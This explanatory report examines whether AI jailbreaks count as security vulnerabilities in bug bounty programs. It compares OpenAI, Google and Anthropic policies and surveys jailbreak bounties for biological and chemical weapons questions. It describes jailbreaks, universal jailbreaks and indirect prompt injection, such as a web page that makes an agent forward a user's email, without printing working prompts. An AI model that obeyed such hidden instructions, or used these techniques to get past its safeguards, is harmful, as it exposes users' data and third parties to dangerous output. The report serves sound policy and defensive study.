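# Whether AI Jailbreaks Count as Security Vulnerabilities in Bug Bounty Programs

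## What a jailbreak is and how bug bounty programs sort reports of it

In a bug bounty program, a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws in its products. Google has run one for its web services since November 2010. Companies set up these programs to learn of security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a system's security rules, for example by reading or changing data without permission. Since 2023, AI developers have also had to decide whether to pay for reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts that get a model to produce output its safeguards should block. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini, have both declined to do so in their public programs, each with its own wording and exceptions.

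In a typical program, a researcher finds a flaw and submits a report with steps to reproduce it, either through the company's own form or through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, which host bounties for many companies. Staff then triage the report, which means sorting it and judging its severity. They first check whether it is in scope, meaning that it concerns a product and a kind of flaw for which the program accepts or pays for reports. A report outside the scope earns nothing, however skilled the work. For reports within the scope, the payment depends mainly on severity. Scope lists are therefore a good record of what a company considers a flaw worth paying for, although it may still want to know about problems it won't pay for.

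### The user as attacker and the user as victim

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and some add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A user who jailbreaks a model gets past these protections from within the conversation and obtains output that the developer's rules prohibit. Some jailbreaks produce a single answer that the model should have withheld, while a universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful outputs. Neither kind has to involve another customer's account or data.

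Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, harms a user who has broken no rule. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them at the user's expense. The danger is greater with agents, which are AI systems that browse, send messages or change files on a user's behalf. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page might follow a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail.

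The shorter phrase "prompt injection" is ambiguous, because people also use it for a user's own attempt to override a model's instructions. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed prompt injections, along with jailbreaks, as excluded from Google's 2025 program. The same article said Google pays for reports of attacks that alter a victim's account or leak a victim's data, and hidden instructions are an obvious way to carry out such attacks. The two lists are consistent only if the exclusion is limited to injections that users type into their own sessions.

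### The rules since 2023

OpenAI opened its bounty program on 11 April 2023, offering $200 for low-severity findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the detailed rules on Bugcrowd's site, which put issues with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless they had an additional and directly verifiable security impact on a service that the program covered. OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form, saying they are not discrete bugs it can fix directly. Under these rules, a prompt that exposed somebody else's data could qualify for a reward, but not one that only made ChatGPT write something offensive.

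On 26 October 2023, Google published more detailed criteria, with a table showing which attack scenarios were in scope (Google, 2023). Prompt injections were in scope if the victim could not see them and they changed the victim's account or assets. Stealing a confidential model's exact architecture or weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, was also in scope. Extracting the hidden instructions that start a model's session counted only if those instructions contained sensitive information. Using a product to generate rule-breaking, misleading or false content "in your own session" was out of scope, and Google gave jailbreaks as the example. Google took those reports through a separate channel.

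Google also excluded harmful uses that other tools already make possible, such as getting a model to answer a harmful question whose answer is already online. This exclusion is based on capability gain, also called uplift, which is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do that other available tools and models do not.

These criteria belonged to a program that already paid for more than security flaws. Google calls its bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs), and its Abuse VRP covered abuse risks, Google's term for product features that work as built but that people can misuse to cause damage. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of a technique for shifting a listing's score on Google Maps with a large number of fake reviews that Google's systems fail to notice. Google paid between $100 and $13,337 for such reports, depending on impact and probability, and gave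 only a credit in its hall of fame for the least serious. Google excluded jailbreaks even though they seem to fit this category, since the attacker misuses a working product. So the fact that a jailbreak does not count as a classic security vulnerability cannot by itself explain the exclusion.

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports out of the Abuse VRP and into a dedicated AI VRP. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that two Google security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, admitted the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The new program puts abuse and security issues under one set of rules. It sends content-based safety concerns, including jailbreaks, to the feedback mechanism inside each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) says this mechanism captures details that Google's safety teams need, such as the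 model version.

Google's highest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini Apps or the AI features of Google Search. The same attack on a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives the maximum after Google applies its multipliers, $30,000.

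On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security program (OpenAI, 2026). The new program takes issues that carry real abuse or safety risks even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Much of the program concerns agents, and OpenAI will pay for reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions or get around controls against automated use. Rewards go up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues that come with clear recommended fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI keeps discretion over every payment.

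OpenAI kept jailbreaks out of its public program, though it runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. It gives two mild examples of jailbreaks it will not pay for, one that makes a model use rude language and one that makes it return information anyone can easily find with a search engine. More serious jailbreaks might still qualify, because OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and OpenAI could take discrete steps to remedy it.

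One of the listed categories involves a method close to a jailbreak. A researcher can earn a reward for getting a model to output proprietary information related to its reasoning, possibly using only prompts in their own chat. OpenAI seems to draw the line by what the model outputs, and it pays for reports that expose its own secrets but not for forbidden content in general. Google similarly judges disclosures of hidden session instructions by how sensitive they are.

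The changes since then have concerned money and other products. Google's overhaul in spring 2026 dealt with Android and Chrome (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026. Critical vulnerabilities in core products now earn base rewards of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, with a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme on top (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Pogorelec reports no change to the treatment of jailbreaks.

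### Four reports under both sets of rules

Suppose that a researcher has four findings, each of which works on both companies' products, and reports all of them to both companies.

| Finding | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rude text in the researcher's own chat | In-product feedback; no payment | Out of scope in both bounties; no payment |
| Harmful instructions in the researcher's own chat | In-product feedback; no payment | Out of scope as a jailbreak; payment only by case-by-case exception or in a private campaign |
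| A web page that makes an agent leak a user's email | AI VRP; base reward up to $15,000 | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time; up to $7,500 |
| Access to another person's account | General VRP, or AI VRP if the attack runs through an AI feature; up to $20,000 in the AI VRP | Security Bug Bounty; base reward up to $30,000 if critical, up to $100,000 if exceptional |

The rude text is an easy case, since OpenAI names it outright and Google's "own session" rule plainly covers it. It is harder to accept that the harmful instructions belong in the same category, because a working guide to something dangerous matters far more than an insult. Google's rules still treat the two the same way, because the test is whose session the content appears in, so triage staff never consider severity. If the instructions are already online, Google's exclusion for things that other tools can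 do also applies.

At OpenAI, the researcher could try the case-by-case exception but would have to show both a direct path to user harm and a discrete remedy. A single bad answer to one prompt would probably fail the remedy requirement, because OpenAI has held from the start that model safety issues rarely have such a remedy.

With the leaked email, the attacker again uses only text that steers a model, but this time both companies pay, because private data has left the control of a victim other than the attacker. OpenAI also requires the attack to be reproducible. Hidden text that captures the agent in six tries out of ten qualifies, but four out of ten is too few, even though that rate might satisfy a criminal who can put a page in front of thousands of people. Google's 2023 table set no such percentage. Under OpenAI's original rules, the researcher would have had to argue that the leak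 was a verifiable security impact, but the rules have listed this category explicitly since March 2026.

Bug bounties have always paid for reports of access to another person's account, largely regardless of whether AI is involved. At Google, ordinary web flaws go to the general VRP, which in principle covers any Google web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data. The AI VRP applies if an AI feature provides the access. OpenAI directs researchers who can reach data or functions beyond their permissions to its Security Bug Bounty. Its teams reroute submissions between its two programs, so a report won't necessarily be rejected because it was sent to the wrong one.

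### How other vendors treat jailbreaks

The best evidence on the industry beyond OpenAI and Google is a University of Edinburgh survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). It was first posted as a draft and then revised for USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference on computer security. The sample came from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories, which yielded 264 vendors after duplicates were merged. Piao, Li and Woods looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on the major bounty platforms, in the standard file that websites use to publish security contacts, and through web searches.

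Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 vendors. In the final version, they put the share of vendors without an established policy at 36% and the share that mentions AI risks at 18%. About 40% of vendors ran a paid bounty program. Another 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure program, which takes reports and gives researchers some protection from prosecution but no money.

The researchers closely read the policies of the 48 vendors that make up the 18%. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 passages, with high agreement, and one of them then coded the rest. They then counted how often policies placed each kind of AI issue in or out of scope. Some of the counts are below.

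| Kind of issue | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree most on issues that policies define by the security rule an attacker breaks, such as data access. They lean clearly towards excluding jailbreaks, but the sample of 264 companies contains only 11 mentions of jailbreaking. This evidence doesn't show that most AI vendors refuse to pay for jailbreaks, because most have published nothing on the subject.

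A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still act on AI reports. Piao and colleagues sorted vendors into three groups: 46 that clarify how they handle AI reports, 115 whose policies do not mention AI, and 103 that either reject AI reports or, in 96 cases, have no reporting channel. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is in the second group, yet it has patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code of their choosing. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their submission forms, so researchers can file AI reports with companies that have never said whether they want them.

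These policies also change quickly. The researchers counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025, the first in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Their count ends before Google's AI VRP and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty launched. They classed OpenAI as a "back channel" vendor, one that takes reports of AI issues outside its bounty and without reward. Since March 2026, that label no longer fits how OpenAI handles hijacked agents, though it still broadly fits how it handles jailbreaks.

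The survey also compared the issues vendors accept with publicly reported AI failures. The AI Incident Database collects reports of such failures from journalists, users and researchers. Piao and colleagues matched 320 of its incidents, up to December 2024, to vendors that mention AI in their policies. Content safety accounted for 41% of these incidents (26% discrimination and toxicity, 15% misinformation), but only 5% of vendors treated such issues as in scope for vulnerability reports. Privacy compromises, which bounty programs readily pay for, made up 11% of incidents.

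The 41% does not measure jailbreaks, because many of these incidents needed no attacker. A model can insult or mislead a person who asked it an ordinary question. The database also relies heavily on media coverage, so it overrepresents failures that make news relative to technical flaws that a vendor fixes quietly. The comparison does establish that a large share of the publicly recorded harm is of a kind for which few programs pay bounties. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track such harms through dedicated safety channels and share enough data for outside researchers to study them, but they do not argue that bounties should cover these harms.

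## The arguments for and against calling a jailbreak a vulnerability

Vendors seldom explain at length why they reject reports of AI issues. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, the revised version of the Edinburgh survey, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) counted the reasons vendors give, across all kinds of AI issues. Insufficient demonstrable impact came up eight times, expected model behaviour seven, poor reproducibility five, low risk four and the impossibility of a patch two. OpenAI and Google both cite the impossibility of a patch when they reject jailbreaks. Google also holds that a jailbreak stays within the user's own session, and that a bounty is the wrong way to handle content problems.

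### The user's own session

Security engineers call a flaw a vulnerability if it lets somebody cross a boundary between parties with different permissions, such as two customers, or a customer and an administrator. Google applies this test when it objects that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

One reply is that the safeguard is itself a boundary between what the developer lets users have and what it withholds. This argument is hard to apply when a developer describes its safeguards only in general terms, because nobody can say exactly which rule a jailbreak broke. But some developers are now more specific. When Anthropic returned its Claude Fable 5 model to public use in 2026, it published a detailed list of the harms that the model's safety classifiers should and should not prevent. A prompt that gets past the classifiers and produces a harm they should prevent breaks a written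 rule that they were built specifically to enforce.

OpenAI's rewards for reports of ways to evade account suspensions also support this reply. Someone who evades a suspension may harm no other customer, since they are getting around a restriction the company placed on them. Because OpenAI already pays for reports of some attacks of this kind, it needs a different reason to exclude jailbreaks.

The other reply is that a jailbreak can harm people who never used the chatbot, such as someone who opens a phishing email it wrote. The clearest case of a security body taking this view is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates vulnerability reports between researchers and vendors. The centre gave the two jailbreaks a numbered vulnerability note, the format it uses for flaws in ordinary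 software. It warned that attackers could use the chatbots to produce phishing emails and malware, and that working through a legitimate service could hide their activity.

Still, the centre called both jailbreaks "of low severity on their own". It considered the risk higher because almost exactly the same wording worked on many services. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the centre that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that the internal details its model had seemed to reveal were hallucinations. DeepSeek might have answered differently if real internal details had leaked. OpenAI, for instance, pays for prompts that expose its models' proprietary reasoning.

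The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for rude or silly output, which harms nobody outside the chat. It fails when the safeguard exists to protect other people, such as one that stops a model from writing malware. Even then, a jailbreak leads to harm less directly than a conventional breach does. Someone who breaks into an account has the victim's data as soon as the attack works, but someone who obtains harmful instructions must still carry them out, and might have been able to do the same harm without them.

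In an essay on prompt injection, the security researcher Joseph Thacker distinguishes between a flaw and the route an attacker uses to exploit it. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent forward a user's mail, the text is the route, and the flaw is that the agent can send private mail to strangers without asking. An ordinary jailbreak involves no second system, so the prompt is the route and the only possible flaw is the safeguard's failure. Whether that failure is a vulnerability depends on whether the developer treats the safeguard as a security control or as a best effort at good behaviour.

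### Fixing one technique and fixing them all

OpenAI said in 2023 that model safety issues have no direct fix and often need "substantial research and a broader approach", according to TechTarget. Google has gone further, saying that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible".

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns from examples when to refuse, so the boundary between what it should and should not answer is only approximate. Better training data makes the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, and attackers can search for its mistakes. Engineers can often fix ordinary software by changing the faulty code, but a model has no equivalent code to change, and training it to refuse one wording may not stop it from answering a close paraphrase. Charles Ye,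 an independent researcher who co-wrote a paper on how models mistake who is giving them instructions, says in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* that there is "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable".

The argument against OpenAI and Google's position is that a bounty has never required a company to eliminate a whole class of flaw. Web developers have been fixing the same few kinds of bug for decades, and no program refuses a report because a similar bug will turn up next month. AI developers also act on particular jailbreaks, collecting attacks that work, often from hired testers, and training the next model to resist them. Anthropic retrained a classifier in response to the jailbreak at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute.

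Sustained work on defences also makes a measurable difference, at least for a while. CNAS cites Anthropic's January 2026 report that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against its defences and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a stronger automated method of attack. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The January result was progress against the attacks of its day, but it did not predict how other defences would fare against newer attacks.

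Fixing a jailbreak can also harm legitimate users, which is less common with ordinary bugs. Legitimate customers lose nothing when a company repairs a flaw that exposes private messages, but a classifier that blocks more attacks will usually block more harmless requests too. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously enough to block some harmless requests. In remarks on the Fable 5 case highlighted by Willison (2026), vulnerability disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the capability in question without harming people who use it for defence. GitHub makes a milder version of this argument in its bounty policy, which accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability.

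A complaint from December 2026 is relevant to both positions. Dave Kuszmar, who reported one of the two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's note, later described seven jailbreaks of large language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he retried one of them, which he calls Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). He says the company has not answered his reports. The CERT Coordination Center had notified Anthropic about Inception on 6 March 2025, and its note, last revised that April, contains no statement from the company.

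This case supports OpenAI and Google less than it first appears to. A developer with every reason to stop a known attack apparently failed to do so, but an endless supply of new jailbreaks cannot explain why an old one still works word for word. Kuszmar thinks even the most basic blocklist should have caught it. Anthropic may have fixed the problem in one model and lost the fix in a later one, closed the ticket as "resolved" without fixing anything, or decided that the answers were not dangerous enough to block. One successful retest cannot show which explanation is right, and Kuszmar is the only source for the account.

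The complaint is stronger evidence about developers' follow-up than about what is technically possible. Software teams catch recurring bugs by keeping the original report as a test and running it against each new version. An AI developer could do the same with known jailbreaks, even if it could never anticipate the next one. Kuszmar draws a broader conclusion. He wants slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research before society relies further on these systems, according to AInauten's summary of *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an IEEE Spectrum article on his work. His view is close to OpenAI's position that the remedy is research, though he treats the need for research as a reason to release models cautiously.

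OpenAI and Google are therefore right about jailbreaks as a class, but their case is weaker for a particular technique, especially a universal one, because a developer can reproduce it, block it and retest it. The argument justifies refusing to pay for every new wording that gets a forbidden answer, but it doesn't show that a jailbreak is never a vulnerability.

### Individual rewards and long-term trends

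Google also objects to the format of a bounty, which rewards a researcher fairly quickly for a single finding. Google says content problems require it to study trends across many reports. If a model gives one user an insulting answer, staff learn little from the transcript alone. They need to know how often it happens, in which version and in what context, and they may learn more from a thousand unpaid reports sent from inside the product than from one polished submission.

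Another worry is the number of reports that jailbreaks could generate. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Finding such a flaw takes some skill, but anyone with access to a chatbot can attempt a jailbreak and then reword it for a second submission. Piao and colleagues observe that vendors already struggle to encourage AI reports without attracting many that have no security implications.

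This is a good argument about where reports should go, but it is irrelevant to whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. A company could call jailbreaks vulnerabilities and still decline to pay for them, as companies with unpaid disclosure programs do for every kind of flaw. The argument also applies to some content problems better than others. Staff need to see trends across many conversations to detect bias, but one person's demonstration is enough to establish a universal jailbreak. OpenAI evidently accepts that a bounty can work for universal jailbreaks, since it runs private campaigns on biological risk.

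A researcher who reports a jailbreak through a feedback channel may get neither money nor an answer. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that even experienced AI researchers have trouble working out where to send a report, partly because developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. They think this contributes to a poor reporting culture in which people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. A public post may warn other users, but it also gives attackers the method before the developer has responded.

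### Answers available elsewhere and attacks that sometimes fail

Both companies decline to pay for a forbidden answer that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI's broader condition, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, excludes bypasses of its content rules "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". This is the most persuasive of the companies' reasons, because fixing a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new protects nobody.

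Its limit is that it applies to a single answer, while a jailbreak is a method that may produce many. Kuszmar's techniques yielded recipes for petrol bombs, which are not hard to find, but also advice on setting up a uranium enrichment facility. A triager who saw only the recipes would conclude the jailbreak was trivial. Researchers also have good legal and moral reasons to demonstrate a technique on something mild. The fair comparison is therefore between what is already available and the worst material the technique can unlock. Making that comparison takes far more work than a quick web search, and it is the basis for using capability gain to score severity.

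The objection about reproducibility is weaker. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time, and triage staff do need some assurance that a report is not a fluke. Meta excludes AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Microsoft, which has a separate severity table for AI flaws, describes one category of attack as inputs with a "deterministic, but highly unexpected" result.

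OpenAI's threshold for hijacked agents is a 50% success rate, which provides assurance that an attack is reproducible without requiring it to work every time. Staff could test a jailbreak the same way, by running it repeatedly and recording how often it succeeds.

A low success rate should arguably matter less for jailbreaks than for hijacked agents, because a jailbreaker can try again, while an attacker who hides text on a web page may get only one chance at each victim. If a prompt works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A developer can reduce that chance by suspending accounts that keep triggering its classifiers, but that relies on a second defence, and the prompt still works. Some jailbreaks are also highly repeatable, as the CERT Coordination Center found when nearly identical wording worked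 across competing services.

### Two readings and a spell-checker

Piao and colleagues offer two readings of these policies. On the first, AI flaws are ordinary security flaws. A vendor that only adds its AI products to an existing scope list assumes that its old criteria will work for them, and for many reports they will. If customer data leaks, the vendor should pay whether the attacker used a malformed database query or a prompt. Rewards fit this reading fairly well. Of the 33 bounty programs with public information on AI rewards, 20 pay for AI flaws on the same scale as other flaws, nine generally pay more, and four pay less.

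On this reading, a jailbreak report looks like a complaint about harm that doesn't belong in a security program. Piao and colleagues compare AI models with spell-checkers. A spell-checker improves the spelling and grammar of abusive or false text, and nobody could submit that as a bug. On this view, AI is new in that people expect the tool to prevent harm.

The spell-checker comparison explains why harmful output is not in itself a vulnerability, but it is less convincing for jailbreaks. AI developers have promised that their models will refuse some harmful requests, and they have built classifiers to keep that promise. A spell-checker's maker has not promised that it will refuse to correct hateful letters, and it has no filter for a user to get past. If it had one, a way around it would at least be a defect in the product, and could be a serious one if other people's safety depended on the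 filter.

Piao and colleagues think this first reading gives vendors too much credit. Most vendors have no policy on AI flaws, and the researchers suspect they have not yet considered the question. The companies that handle the most reports, such as Google and Microsoft, have written special rules, which suggests that vendors start to treat AI differently as they gain experience.

On the second reading, AI flaws are special. Vendors send them to separate addresses. In what the researchers call a provocative simplification, data scientists receive them there instead of software engineers. A data scientist may have to retrain a model to fix anything. This worries the researchers because it means companies are selling products they admit they can never fully fix. They recall the security engineer Ross Anderson's criticism of software firms that shipped early and left customers to bear the risk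 until a later version.

Piao and colleagues do not settle on whether AI security is new. AI developers may improve their safeguards each year, but the software industry also spent decades adding defences to insecure products while researchers broke each one and proposed another. That history leads them back to the idea that AI security isn't new. Both readings can be true of jailbreaks, because the underlying weakness is specific to learned systems, but the work of receiving a report, blocking a technique and checking that it stays blocked is familiar to any security team.

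### Flaws as a wider category

Some researchers would avoid the dispute over "vulnerability" by collecting reports under a broader term, "flaw". Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated disclosure of AI flaws in 2024, to cover problems such as bias and misuse as well as security. Longpre and colleagues draw on that work and define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. Jailbreaks qualify because they break the developer's policy on what the model may produce.

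The group studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems differed widely. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, while MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared information with other organisations. Just one had guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can put researchers in legal danger even if they obtained it only to prove that a safeguard had failed.

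Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source form that accepts every kind of flaw. The reporter first classifies the problem, then sees only the questions that apply, six of them compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. That would have been useful for Inception, a jailbreak that affected eight services. Usually, someone who finds such a jailbreak must work out which companies it affects and fill in a different form for each.

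FLARE-AI lets each recipient decide how to handle a report, including whether to pay for it. The category of "flaw" is also too broad to rank problems, since it may include both a universal jailbreak and a chatbot's invented fact. Sending a report to more recipients doesn't guarantee a response either. The CERT Coordination Center contacted seven companies about the 2025 jailbreaks and recorded a statement only from DeepSeek, although it also wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services.

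CNAS proposes that the US government take on part of the job of handling jailbreak reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, and the National Security Agency would receive the reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and try variants on models from different companies. They would then assess how severe each jailbreak is and decide when the public could learn the details. Outside experts would therefore check a developer's assessment of its own model, which neither a bounty nor a feedback form requires.

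## Bounties that pay for jailbreaks

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, much as OpenAI and Google do. Under the rules it posted on HackerOne in May 2026, the bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and researchers should email jailbreaks to a different address. But Anthropic has run separate bounties for jailbreaks since August 2024, and OpenAI has done so since July 2025. Both companies avoid most of their own objections by paying only for a narrow kind of jailbreak, under conditions they set in advance.

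### How a jailbreak bounty works

A jailbreak bounty sets a specific test that a researcher can pass or fail, because no single report can settle whether a model is safe from jailbreaks. The developer names a harm, writes a fixed set of questions about it that the model should refuse, and pays for a single technique that gets detailed answers to all of them. The developer also chooses who may take part and usually requires participants to keep their findings confidential.

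Anthropic announced its first program of this kind in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offering up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) noted that Anthropic had also signed voluntary White House commitments that included making it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

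Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results that are evidently from this program. Anthropic trains these safety classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and prohibited content. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the classifiers, answer ten prohibited questions. Nobody found a single technique that worked on all ten.

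That prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without classifiers. The lighter version needed about 24% more computing power than an unguarded model. The bounty result therefore applies to a stricter system than the one Anthropic meant to deploy.

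When a bounty names a specific harm, triage staff don't have to argue about whether rude text matters, but every other harm goes untested. Anthropic mentioned cybersecurity when it announced the program, but the prototype blocked only CBRN knowledge, so its success is not evidence of how well it would handle requests for malware.

The fixed questions give staff a clear standard and an attack they can repeat. They also show the most harmful material a technique can unlock, which a mild demonstration cannot. But a detailed answer is not necessarily useful. In Anthropic's public demo in February 2025, Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. This method checks whether the safeguards held back information the model could otherwise provide, but it does not measure capability gain, because the same material might be in a textbook.

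Requiring one technique for all the questions addresses the worry about endless rewordings, since a new phrasing that unlocks only one answer doesn't win the main prize. Anthropic's security bounty similarly pays one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. But a real attacker has no reason to stick to one technique. In the February demo, 339 people got past the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four got past the last. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two people also had detailed answers to all eight questions, and those answers would have been just as useful to someone planning an attack.

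A developer that selects participants limits the number of reports and keeps questions about weapons within a vetted group, but it learns only how that group fares. The closed bounty produced no universal jailbreak in two months. The February demo was open to anyone, and participants found one within a week, after about 3,700 hours of attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the demo had fewer questions and its automated grader showed people immediately whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker could learn that only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and update the classifiers in response.

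Confidentiality keeps a working jailbreak from spreading before the developer has blocked it, but it also leaves the developer as the only judge of what counted as a success. After the demo, Anthropic explained why it had not treated all four jailbreaks as universal, so outsiders could at least disagree. They have had much less information about the closed programs.

### The programs since May 2025

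In its next closed bounty, Anthropic (2025) let participants attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet while it prepared the stricter protections that its safety policy requires for more capable models. The program ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported no results in its closing notice.

Anthropic also began accepting reports from the public of universal jailbreaks found on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. The submission form gave a specific question about biological weapons that the model had to answer, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic promised to contact successful submitters within seven days but did not explicitly offer money. The same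 post puts the top reward in Anthropic's invitation-only program at $35,000, for a technique that gets the model to answer a preset group of biological questions.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI started offering rewards for them the same month. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt in a fresh conversation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts, which is closer to how an attacker would work. OpenAI chose participants from a list of trusted testers and from applicants, who had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan.

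OpenAI kept the same prizes in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) but also required that the winning prompt not trigger its moderation. For the next campaign, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), it cut the questions to five and no longer listed a fixed prize for using several prompts. The campaign covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an application for OpenAI's coding agent, so a jailbreak that worked on the same model in ChatGPT would not have qualified.

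On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these campaigns into a standing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The program covers OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward. There seems to have been no separate campaign for GPT-6. OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about changes in scope, so outsiders cannot be sure whether the program now includes GPT-6 or its successors.

| Program | Period | Top reward | Test |
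|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, classifier prototype | Announced August 2024 | $15,000 | Ten CBRN questions |
| Anthropic, public demo | 3–10 February 2025 | $20,000 | Eight chemical weapons questions |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ended 18 May 2025 | $25,000 | Universal jailbreak on CBRN topics |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | $25,000 | Ten biological and chemical questions |
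| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | $25,000 | Ten biological and chemical questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 23 April to 27 July 2026 | $25,000, then $50,000 | Five biological questions |
| OpenAI, standing program | From July 2026 | $50,000 | Preset biological challenge |

OpenAI appears to have published no results from any of its campaigns. The prizes may have gone unclaimed, or OpenAI may have paid winners who cannot talk about it. The higher reward is consistent with either explanation, since a company might raise a prize because nobody had won it or because the winning reports were valuable.

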